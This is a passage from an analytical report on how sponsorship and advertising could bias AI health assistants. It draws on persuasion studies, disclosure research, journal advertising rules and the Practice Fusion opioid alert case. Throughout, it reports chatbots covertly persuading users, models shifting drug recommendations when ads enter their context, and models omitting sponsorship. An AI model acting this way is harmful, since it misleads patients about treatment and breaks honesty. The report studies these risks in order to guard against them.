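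A smaller experiment within the same project is closer to a medical question. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either balanced or favourable towards it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Unlike in the main experiment, all participants were already discussing the subject.

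Political opinions may also be harder to change than a choice between pills. The covert chatbot argued against opinions people already held, while most patients have no prior view on which of two blood pressure drugs is better.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about 0.12 standard deviations, but a company that depends on subscriptions or repeat visits would have some reason to care. Patients get less protection from this, because a general sense that an assistant is biased would not tell them which of its answers to distrust.

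*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the world outside them. One such study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI raised nearly three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed the other party was an AI. They thought there was little point in trying to change a machine's mind.

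The results from the Chinese hospital don't fit easily with Tadepalli's view. Patients there were free to ignore the chatbot, and most did, but the average patient's care still changed. The chatbot gave advice to people who wanted it before an appointment, rather than arguing for a position. A sponsored health assistant would also be most useful to its sponsor at that point.

### From conversations to changed treatments

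Nobody has followed a sponsor's suggestion from a chat to a prescription. A rough calculation can still show how the separate findings fit together and where the largest gap is:

changed treatments = conversations × exposure × shift in advice × share who act × share of doctors who agree

Suppose an invented assistant puts drug advertisements into the model's context and has a million conversations about health. The following values are illustrations, not estimates for any real product:

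1. In 5 per cent of conversations, someone is choosing a treatment and the model has an advertisement for a suitable drug. That leaves 50,000 conversations. (In the Chinese hospital, 11.7 per cent of patients' messages asked about treatment options.)
2. The advertisement changes the recommended drug in 12.6 per cent of those, the shift that Omar and colleagues measured in their test of 12 models. That makes 6,300 changed recommendations.
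3. One person in ten asks a doctor for the drug, which makes 630 requests. This figure is a guess.
4. Doctors agree 37 per cent of the time, as they did when actors with adjustment disorder asked for Paxil. The result is about 233 changed treatments.

The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the others at their middle setting.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Changed treatments per million conversations |
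|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1% | 5% | 12% | 47 to 559 |
| Shift in advice | 3% | 12.6% | 20% | 56 to 370 |
| Share who act | 2% | 10% | 80% | 47 to 1,865 |
| Share of doctors who agree | 20% | 37% | 80% | 126 to 504 |

The share of people who act matters most, because its highest plausible value is 40 times its lowest. The low value reflects the survey in which drug advertisements made people no more likely to talk to a doctor. The high value is close to the 80.6 per cent of surveyed chatbot users who told their doctor about using one, although mentioning a chatbot is easier than asking for a particular drug.

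Outsiders are also uncertain about exposure, but the operator can count it in its own records and can set it to zero. OpenAI's current list of permitted health advertisers keeps exposure at zero for prescription drugs. If the list allowed prescription drug advertisements and they entered the model's context, the middle values would imply about 70,000 changed treatments a week among the 300 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT, assuming one conversation each.

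The estimate is about 1 per million conversations with every factor at its lowest value and about 15,000 with every factor at its highest, so 233 is not a forecast. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't affect one another, but an answer that strongly favours the sponsor's drug might both persuade more patients to ask for it and make more doctors suspicious.

Whether people act on a recommendation may depend largely on when they receive it. The hospital chatbot recommended a test without reservation in about 55 per cent of its replies, and using it raised testing by 16 percentage points. Roughly three in ten of those recommendations therefore led to an extra test, after both the patient and the doctor had a say in the decision. In the calculation above, fewer than four in a hundred changed recommendations lead to a changed treatment. The hospital's patients were about to see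 a doctor anyway, and agreeing to a test is probably easier than switching drugs. If sponsored recommendations led to changed treatments as often as the chatbot's recommendations led to extra tests, the 6,300 changed recommendations would produce about 1,800 changed treatments instead of 233.

Some cases involve fewer steps. People can buy a dietary supplement without a doctor's agreement, so the 630 people who acted would buy it. When a doctor asks the assistant, no patient has to remember the drug's name and bring it up. If doctors followed half of the 6,300 changed recommendations, 3,150 treatments would change, but no experiment has measured how often doctors follow a recommendation that an advertisement has changed.

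Chen and colleagues' design could provide the missing figure for patients. A hospital could offer patients a chatbot before appointments and randomly vary which of two equally suitable, equally priced drugs it mentions first. Prescription records would then show how often the order determines which drug a patient receives.

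## Disclosing the sponsor

Medicine's most common safeguard against commercial influence is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it and that some require nothing else. If sponsorship can distort an AI assistant's advice, whether disclosure would help depends on why it works for doctors, when it does.

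People use the word for three different arrangements:

- Telling the person advised. A doctor mentions that a drug's maker pays her, so that the patient can give her recommendation less weight or ask someone else.
- Publishing payments in a register. Doctors may turn down money they would be embarrassed to see listed, and researchers can compare payments with prescriptions.
- Reporting to an overseer. A doctor tells her hospital about the payment, and the hospital can keep her off the committee that chooses its drugs. The patient doesn't have to do anything, or even know.

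### What American drug companies must report

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, the law behind Open Payments, requires drug and device makers and group purchasing organisations (which negotiate prices for hospitals) to report payments each year. In 2026 they must report any payment or gift worth at least $13.82, according to *Data Collection*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. They can leave out smaller ones unless the recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13. A company could therefore buy a doctor ten $13 lunches in a year and report none of them.

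The law covers payments to physicians, physician assistants, several kinds of advanced practice nurse, and teaching hospitals (Michigan State Medical Society, *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th*, 2026). The register lists 17.07 million records for 2025. The total includes $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, and $3.92 billion for everything else, such as meals and speaking fees (PALTmed, *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data*, 2026).

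AI companies are not on the law's list of recipients, so a drug maker apparently does not have to report what it pays to advertise in an assistant. The register would include a $14 lunch for one doctor but not the estimated $150 million a year that advertisers spend on OpenEvidence. There are probably exceptions. For example, a drug maker that paid a teaching hospital to offer patients a sponsored assistant would presumably have to report the payment, because the hospital is on the list.

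### Whether publicity changes payments and prescribing

Massachusetts introduced its own disclosure law in 2009, several years before the national register, so researchers could compare its doctors with those in other states. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims from counties on either side of the state border. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics relative to their neighbours than they had before.

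Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found a similar fall in brand-name prescriptions among 5,730 doctors in five states. The fall was concentrated in drugs that had large sales forces before the law, as one would expect if the law weakened the influence of promotion. It also began before the state released any data, so patients cannot have caused it by looking up their doctors. Chao and Larkin suggest instead that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased.

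UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, reports a modest overall fall of about 4 per cent, but no significant change among the doctors who received the most from industry. That exception would be a serious limitation, but it is less certain than the overall fall, because the summary gives smaller numbers of doctors and drugs than the published paper and may describe an earlier version of the analysis. Massachusetts also restricted gifts and meals under the same law, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall.

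It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Generic prescriptions fell too in Guo and colleagues' study, though by less. Manchanda told Medical Xpress, in *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017), that doctors watching their own behaviour might be prescribing too little. Chao and Larkin lean towards the opposite explanation, that drug company meals had been leading doctors to prescribe to people who needed no drug. Neither study tracked patients' health. If patients needed some of the statins that doctors no longer prescribed, as Grennan and colleagues' work on heart specialists suggests they might have, the law did harm as well as good.

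Earlier laws achieved less. Pham-Kanter and colleagues compared Maine and West Virginia, which passed disclosure laws in 2004, with similar states that had none. Medical Economics reports that brand-name statins lost 0.8 percentage points in Maine compared with New Hampshire and 5.3 points compared with Rhode Island. West Virginia's law had little or no effect. The Maine result is hard to rely on because two reasonable comparisons gave such different estimates.

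Public disclosure has had even less effect on the payments themselves. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. When the national data went online, average monthly payments did not change significantly, though they may have risen for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a similar result from states that required public disclosure, where payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. One possible explanation is that drug companies use the register to find out which doctors their competitors value.

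### What patients do with the information

Telling patients directly about their doctors' industry payments seems to change little. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some appointment reminders disclosed these payments, with or without an explanation of the risks and benefits, and others did not.

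Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. Among the 867 who attended and completed a survey, those who had received it knew more about their doctor's finances but trusted the doctor and the hospital just as much. They had evidently read the letter, so failure to read it doesn't explain the result.

A patient with an appointment has few good options, however. Finding another specialist takes time, and the letter did not say whether the money had affected any particular prescription. Someone using an assistant can switch to a competing one in seconds, so she might make more use of the same information, but only if she thought it mattered. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey about cancer trials in which more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties.

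### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a suggested value from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. Cain's dissertation gives the averages for 147 participants and six jars.

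| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but they widened the gap between the suggestion and their own answer by only about $2.50. Their errors grew, and they earned less than they would have without the disclosure.

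The jars in the experiment held $18.16 on average and people tended to guess low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The average answer from the group told about the conflict was almost exactly right, even though the individual answers were further off. Cain and colleagues then ran a second experiment using the sale prices of real houses, which people could judge better. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand and kept the same partner for several rounds. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

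According to Cain and colleagues, advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. In follow-up studies, some advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back. Participants also judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first.

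### Feeling obliged to follow the advice

A listener who distrusts advice may still follow it, to avoid offending the adviser. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games for prizes. One game was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers could win a prize only if the person picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended the worse game, 52 per cent of people chose it if they did not know about the adviser's interest, and 81 per cent chose it if the adviser disclosed that interest. People who were told about the interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it.

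Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, tested disclosure again on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business clothes offered 253 passengers $5 for completing a survey, then let them swap the $5 for a lottery worth slightly less on average. Without advice, 8 per cent chose the lottery. The share rose to 20 per cent when he recommended it, and to 42 per cent when he added that he would get a small bonus if they chose it.

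In three further experiments, the adviser was a doctor, and disclosure never made people more willing to follow his advice. In two of the three, it made them less willing. Participants listened to a recording of the doctor and imagined being the patient. Disclosure made them trust him less and worry more about seeming to accuse him of bias. Sah and colleagues argue that people underestimate how awkward it would feel to refuse in a real consulting room. They may be right, but the evidence that disclosure increases compliance comes from dice games and a study on a ferry, not from patients choosing treatments.

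Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice when advisers have a reputation to protect, when listeners can punish them, or when a professional norm puts clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these studies mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection fits medicine well because many treatment decisions have no clearly right answer.

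### Which effects need a human adviser

Some of these effects depend on the adviser's psychology, so they would not carry over directly to a language model, but others depend only on the person receiving the advice.

| Effect of disclosure | Who has to be human | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser feels free to exaggerate because the listener has had a warning | The adviser | The model has no guilt to relieve, but the operator's staff might |
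| The adviser exaggerates to make up for expected distrust | Neither, if training or testing rewards sales | Possible |
| The listener corrects too little | The listener | Likely |
| The listener trusts the adviser more for being open | The listener | Possible |
| The listener goes along to avoid giving offence | The listener, and probably the adviser | Probably much weaker |

Distrust can lead to exaggeration without anyone planning it. Suppose the company behind the sleep assistant described earlier adds a label to the assistant's supplement advertisements, and clicks fall. If the company keeps releasing whichever version earns more, it will tend to select answers that raise clicks again, perhaps by making supplements sound more useful.

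The listener's failure to correct for bias is the most worrying effect because it does not depend on the adviser. In another experiment from Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

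Fear of giving offence should matter less when the adviser is software. In the dice experiments, people were far less likely to follow the bad recommendation when someone other than the adviser secretly told them of the conflict, or when they could choose in private. A patient reading an answer on her phone can already choose in private. Some people do treat chatbots politely, but they are hardly accusing anyone of corruption when they turn down a chatbot's suggestion.

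### Labels and lower trust

An operator can disclose sponsorship with a label on an advertisement or a statement inside the answer, and either can lower trust in the assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a 2026 experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang, who found that an advertising disclosure on a product the user was looking for can reduce trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral.

A disclosure's effect on trust depends on what it contains. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a conversation with an AI system that flattered its users. A banner stating only that the system was an AI made no difference. Banners that warned about flattery did not reduce the system's influence, but they lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative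 tactics had a much larger effect, lowering the average rating of the agent's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51.

Such warnings may work less well for health advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers had a limited effect on trust in advice that already seemed credible, and that people trusted medical and wellness content more than financial content. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference. The disclaimers were general and did not name a sponsor, so a more specific one might work better.

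But lower trust does not necessarily lead to better choices. The labels in the book experiment left most of the persuasion's effect intact. And when the model writes an answer without the advertisement that appears below it, as OpenAI describes, a patient who trusts the answer less because of the label is making a mistake.

Even when an advertisement reaches the model, a patient cannot tell which answers it changed. Suppose a label persuaded every patient to reject the advertised drug whenever a model recommended it. At the rates in Omar and colleagues' test, about 48 patients in 100 would reject the drug, but roughly 35 of those 48 would have received the same recommendation without the advertising. If the drug suited them, the label would have led them to reject good advice.

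The distrust can also spread to other AI systems. In the experiment with the manipulative agent, participants trusted AI in general less by the end, whether or not they had used the interface that exposed the agent's tactics. A patient with that experience might ignore a sound warning about a drug interaction from an unsponsored assistant.

Honest operators have a commercial reason to disclose as little as they can. A company loses some of its users' trust when it labels its advertisements, but may lose none if it hides a partner in the system prompt. A disclosure rule that applied to every assistant would reduce the disadvantage to companies that disclose, but only if someone could detect the hidden partners.

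A statement inside the answer is also unreliable if the model has to write it, because models often leave out sponsorship when they recommend a product. The operator could use separate software to add the statement whenever a sponsor's material is in the context. A useful statement would give the patient something to act on, for example: "The maker of this drug pays us. These two alternatives are also suitable, and one costs less."

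Research on second opinions supports giving people an alternative to conflicted advice, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that listeners gave conflicted advice its proper weight only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An assistant could meet the first two conditions more easily than a clinic by generating one answer with the sponsor's material and one without it. But an operator that can produce the unsponsored answer could show the patient only that one.

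### A register of sponsors and records for researchers

Generation Patient's *Sponsored Influencer Database* (2026) proposes extending the Open Payments model to social media influencers who promote prescription drugs. The patient group supports a bipartisan bill that would make drug makers and telehealth companies report their payments to these influencers. Adding payments to companies that run AI assistants would be a small further change, though Generation Patient warns that influencer campaigns need their own definitions and reporting dates, and assistants would too.

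Publicity seems to have worked in Massachusetts because doctors did not want to look biased. A register of assistants' sponsors would probably not embarrass operators that already sell advertising openly, such as OpenEvidence, which has told people for years that advertisers fund it. The register might have more effect on deals that operators would rather keep quiet, such as a pharmacy chain paying for a line in the system prompt. It would miss clinics and pharmacies that an operator owns itself, unless the law counted those as sponsors too.

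Disclosure would probably be most useful to researchers, as with Open Payments. If they knew when a sponsorship deal started, they could compare an assistant's answers from before and after, as Carey and colleagues did with prescriptions. They would need the date quickly. According to its *Data Overview*, CMS publishes each year's payments by the end of the following June, so a payment made in January can take almost 18 months to appear. With a similar delay for sponsorship deals, the operator may have replaced the model before researchers learn the date.

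A list of payments would also not show what happened inside the assistant. Researchers would need to know how often an advertisement entered the model's context, on which subjects, and what instructions the model had at the time. Operators cannot safely publish the conversations, because people describe their lives in detail when they ask about their health, and removing names would not always hide who they are. Publishing counts by drug and condition would carry much less risk, as would publishing dated copies of the system prompt with any personal details removed.

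A hospital can demand records of an assistant's sponsors and instructions more easily than the public can, because it can refuse to sign a contract without them. It could require the supplier to report every sponsor, and any change to the instructions, to the committee that chooses the hospital's drugs. The committee could then act before any doctor used the assistant, rather than relying on a busy doctor to notice a label. The records would still not reveal a preference that the developer had built into the model through training or product tests.

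## Separating sponsors from advice, and banning some payments

Disclosure leaves patients and doctors to correct for a sponsor's influence themselves. Separation and prohibition are meant to stop that influence before it reaches them. Separation allows an assistant's operator to take a drug maker's money and run its advertisements, as long as neither affects the advice. Under prohibition, the operator can't take the money. Medicine uses both. A journal can sell an advertisement to the maker of a blood pressure drug if the company has no say over the articles, while a medical school may forbid its students to accept a pen from the same company.

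Separating sponsors from advice fails when a sponsor still influences the advice, which can happen without anyone noticing. Sponsors can get around a ban on payments by paying in ways the rule doesn't cover.

### What journals and medical courses do

Most medical journals earn some of their income from advertising. The usual rule, which the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out in the *Advertising* section of its recommendations, is that journals should not sell an advertisement meant to sit beside editorial content about the same product. Under this rule, the maker of a new blood pressure drug cannot buy the page facing a trial of that drug. Readers are then less likely to mistake the advertisement for part of the findings, and the journal has less to gain from choosing articles that would attract advertisers.

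The JAMA Network's 2016 principles for its journals' websites were stricter because they covered advertising on the same topic as well as the same product. A drug maker could not buy a place beside an article about the disease its drug treats, though the two could still appear together by chance as advertisements rotated through the site. California Healthline's *Drug Companies’ Advertising in on Medical Research Web Sites Raises Concerns* relays an earlier Wall Street Journal report that eMedicine, a reference site for doctors, ran some drug advertisements in the middle of papers about the diseases those drugs treat.

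Journals also separate editors from advertising staff. BMJ Group's *Advertising and sponsorship guidance* (2025) requires staff to keep decisions about which advertisements to take independent of decisions about which articles to publish. The ICMJE gives editors the final decision on advertisements as well as articles, so they can refuse a drug maker's advertisement and the advertising department cannot refuse an article.

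Courses for practising doctors have tighter rules. Most US states require doctors to keep earning education credits, and the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education accredits organisations that award them. Under its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020), a drug company may help pay for a course, but the organiser must choose the content and speakers and control the spending. Nobody may market products in the room during the course or for 30 minutes before and after it. Doctors taking an online course must be able to complete it without seeing product advertisements.

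### What would count as separation in an assistant

A journal's editors can finish an article, which is the same for every reader, before anyone sells the advertising space next to it. An AI assistant writes a new answer to each question while an advertising system chooses something to show with it. The assistant's operator therefore has to separate the writing of answers from the selection of ads, as well as separating the two on the page.

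The advertisement has to stay out of the model's context, because Omar and colleagues found that even a clearly labelled drug advertisement there changed about one answer in eight. It also has to stay out of the context for health advice when a user asks about it. An operator could answer such questions in a fresh conversation and keep that conversation out of the assistant's memory.

Advertising revenue has to stay out of training and product tests. The developers of the invented sleep assistant would have had no reason to favour supplements if they had not seen the revenue figures. But other measures can stand in for revenue. Suppose every answer carries an advertisement and advertisers pay per view. A version that gets people to send six messages instead of five will earn about 20 per cent more, so a team that rewards longer conversations will raise revenue without looking at it.

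The people who sell advertising should have no authority over the people who build the assistant. AI companies normally have no equivalent of a journal editor, and the executives who approve a new model are also responsible for revenue. A company could give a medical officer the power to block an advertisement or a new version of the assistant, and keep the officer's pay independent of advertising.

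Operators would probably find it hardest to stop matching advertisements to the user's question. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* quotes OpenAI's plan to match advertisements with "the topic of your conversation". This matching is worth a lot to advertisers. If one in 50 health questions concerned blood pressure, a blood pressure advertisement shown at random beside health questions would be irrelevant to 49 of every 50 viewers, and its price per view would presumably fall.

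An assistant for doctors could recover some of that value without using the doctor's question to choose advertisements. Cardiology journals carry advertisements for heart drugs because their readers are cardiologists, whichever article they are reading. An assistant could show cardiologists the same advertisements whatever they ask. A public assistant can't do this as easily, because it usually learns about a user's illness from the conversation itself.

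### A drug advertisement beside an answer about its disease

Suppose a doctor asks a clinical AI assistant how to treat type 2 diabetes, and an advertisement for a new diabetes drug appears beside the answer. The model never received the advertisement and was not trained to increase revenue. The operator has kept the sponsor out of the answer, but the doctor's question determined which advertisement appeared.

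The ICMJE rule would forbid placing the ad beside an answer that discusses the advertised drug, as a good answer about treatment often would. The letter of the rule would allow the ad if the answer doesn't mention the drug. The JAMA Network's principles would forbid the ad in both cases, because the advertiser paid to appear beside the topic and did not end up there by chance.

Canada's advertising reviewers have a further reason for refusing. Canadian companies may advertise a prescription drug's name, price and quantity to the public, but not what the drug is for. In *Question 153*, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB) treats an advertisement and a neighbouring consumer article about the disease as a single item, which breaks the rule because readers can work out the drug's purpose. By the same reasoning, if an assistant for patients showed an advertisement below an answer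 about diabetes, the placement would reveal the drug's purpose even if the advertisement contained only a brand name.

Singh and Mello discussed advertising in clinical assistants in a *JAMA* Viewpoint in June 2026. According to EBSCO, which sells a competing product without drug advertisements, they were concerned that advertising appears alongside material that can earn doctors education credit. Showing doctors drug advertisements while they earn credit appears to break the accreditation standards. An operator might reply that the credit comes from a separate activity, but whether that is true would depend on how its product works. EBSCO also objects to showing drug advertisements while doctors wait for an answer, when they have little else to read.

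The operators' main defence is that advertising doesn't affect their answers. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said this, and OpenEvidence has described its advertising and information systems as unconnected. Even if both companies are right, the objection to the placement remains, because the journal rule applies even when nobody suspects an advertiser of influencing the article.

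The harm from placement alone may be small. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, listing sponsored books first had far less effect than instructing the chatbot to persuade. A doctor about to write a prescription might respond more strongly to a well-timed advertisement than someone choosing a novel would. But the evidence so far suggests that operators can best protect patients by keeping sponsors out of the model's context, instructions and training.

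### The opioid alert in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for patient records. It earned some of its revenue by charging drug companies for clinical decision support alerts, which appeared on screen while a doctor was treating a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, gives the fullest account of its deal with an opioid maker. Prosecutors did not name the drug maker, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

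Practice Fusion and the opioid maker began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered helping doctors check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before starting them on long-term opioids, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015 the opioid maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the maker than its extended-release products.

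A Practice Fusion employee forecast that the alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and discuss it with the client instead. The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not specifically encourage use of the maker's products.

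The opioid maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. One of them asked for a box that doctors could tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt the doctors to reconsider the treatment later. The Practice Fusion employee who had closed the deal then sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. The company's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved it. Giving a medical officer the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard unless that person has relevant expertise and is independent of the sale.

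The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it prompted the doctor to choose a follow-up plan from a menu.

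The menu had nine entries, including non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". It gave them all equal prominence and named no brands. The opioid maker did not need its brand on the menu because, by its own account to Practice Fusion, it held 83 per cent of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

In March 2016, about four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. The agency advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release drugs if they used opioids, and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while developing the alert. They still offered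 extended-release opioids as an option for patients with less than severe pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid.

Each treatment on the menu is suitable for some patients, so a reviewer looking for false statements would have found none. The menu was misleading because it offered dangerous drugs to the wrong patients without warning when to avoid them. A sponsored assistant could mislead in the same way by accurately describing a drug to someone who should not take it.

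By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. It ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, at a cost of less than half a cent each. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison can't show how much the alert changed prescribing, because the alert appeared for patients in pain, and doctors with more of those patients would have prescribed more opioids anyway.

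In December 2016, a lawyer for the opioid maker raised concerns that the alert had not had a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The companies kept it running for more than two years.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, this included more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeited proceeds. The rest settled civil claims, including claims over thirteen other sponsored alerts and over whether the software met federal standards. Practice Fusion admitted the facts of the opioid deal, but the other civil claims remained allegations. The law firm Covington noted in *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) that this was the department's first criminal case against a health records company.

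The settlement allowed Practice Fusion to use sponsored alerts only after an independent organisation had reviewed and approved each one. Hughes reported that OpenEvidence now provides its assistant inside hospitals' record systems for free, a price similar to Practice Fusion's. None of the reports on OpenEvidence suggests that it sells influence over its answers, but hospitals could ask for the same kind of outside approval before any sponsor pays for a feature that doctors use during a visit.

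### Where the kickback law stops

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully ask for or accept anything of value in return for recommending, or arranging for someone to order, a product that a federal health programme may pay for. Offering or making such a payment is also a crime.

Practice Fusion's conduct met every part of this definition. The company asked for the money, and its staff's emails showed that it meant to increase prescriptions. The alert suggested the drugs, and federal programmes paid for some of them. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the alert had harmed a particular patient or changed a particular prescription, because the crime was exchanging the alert for money.

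Changing the facts one at a time shows where the statute would probably stop applying to an AI assistant.

| Change to the Practice Fusion case | Would the statute apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The drug maker pays for a line in an assistant's system prompt | Almost certainly | The operator still takes money to recommend a drug |
| The drug maker buys a labelled advertisement that the model never receives | Unclear | An advertisement may not count as the operator's recommendation |
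| The sponsor sells a supplement that users buy with their own money | No | No federal programme pays |
| The operator keeps releasing whichever version earns more from advertising | Probably not | Nobody has agreed to recommend anything in return for money |
| The operator recommends its own pharmacy | Probably not | No outside company pays for the recommendation |
| The model prefers a famous brand because of its training text | No | Nobody has paid the operator |

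A drug maker could not escape the statute just because many of an assistant's users have private insurance. A single instruction in the system prompt would affect everyone who asked, including people on Medicare.

Labelled advertising is harder to classify. In April 2014 a colleague warned a Practice Fusion salesperson that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had "legal implications". The colleague contrasted this with a banner ad that could "influence prescribing behavior", and evidently thought the ad was legally safer even though it might have the same effect on doctors.

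A recent court decision supports part of that view. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man whose company sold orthopaedic braces. He had paid marketing firms to find interested patients, whose doctors then received forms to sign. The court held that the payments were not illegal kickbacks, partly because the firms had no control over the doctors, who rejected most of the orders. The operator of a public assistant could make a similar argument, since a patient still has to persuade her doctor. The argument would be weaker for a clinical assistant that advises doctors, and courts elsewhere may interpret the statute differently.

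The statute is weakest against influence that develops through product testing. Prosecutors could prove Practice Fusion's intent because its staff had discussed the expected sales by email. If software automatically selects the version of an assistant that earns the most, there may be no such emails and no intent to prove.

### Banning gifts and advertising

Rules against gifts are broader than the kickback law because they apply whether or not anyone expects something in return. King and colleagues (2013), in the *BMJ*, examined whether such rules at medical schools had a lasting effect. At 14 US schools that had restricted gifts by 2004, they compared what doctors who graduated before and after the restrictions prescribed in 2008 and 2009. They made the same comparison between graduates of similar schools.

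The researchers measured how often doctors chose three newly marketed psychiatric drugs over older drugs of the same type. None of the three was a major advance. Doctors who had trained under a gift restriction had 56 per cent lower odds of choosing the stimulant lisdexamfetamine and 75 per cent lower odds of choosing the antipsychotic paliperidone. Their odds of choosing the antidepressant desvenlafaxine did not differ significantly from those of other doctors.

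These reductions are much larger than those in most research on drug promotion, but they are imprecise. The result for paliperidone is compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 15 to 93 per cent. Schools also chose their own policies, and those that restricted gifts may also have begun teaching students to be more sceptical of new drugs. Still, the study suggests that limiting promotion during training can affect what doctors prescribe years later. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant would be to keep commercial rewards out of the model's training, because a preference learned there can also persist after the payments stop.

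The European Union's 2001 directive on medicines requires member states to ban advertising prescription drugs to the public. The ban covers promotion in any form, so it should apply to chatbots as well as television. But drug companies may advertise to doctors, so a company could sponsor a European equivalent of OpenEvidence. They may also publish information about a disease if it does not refer to a medicine, even indirectly.

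An assistant could make that last exception more important. In the earlier example of an underdiagnosed heart condition, the advertisement names no drug, but the assistant does when the user asks about treatment. The Canadian reviewers judge an advertisement together with the text beside it, which would help here if a regulator extended the approach to the rest of the conversation.

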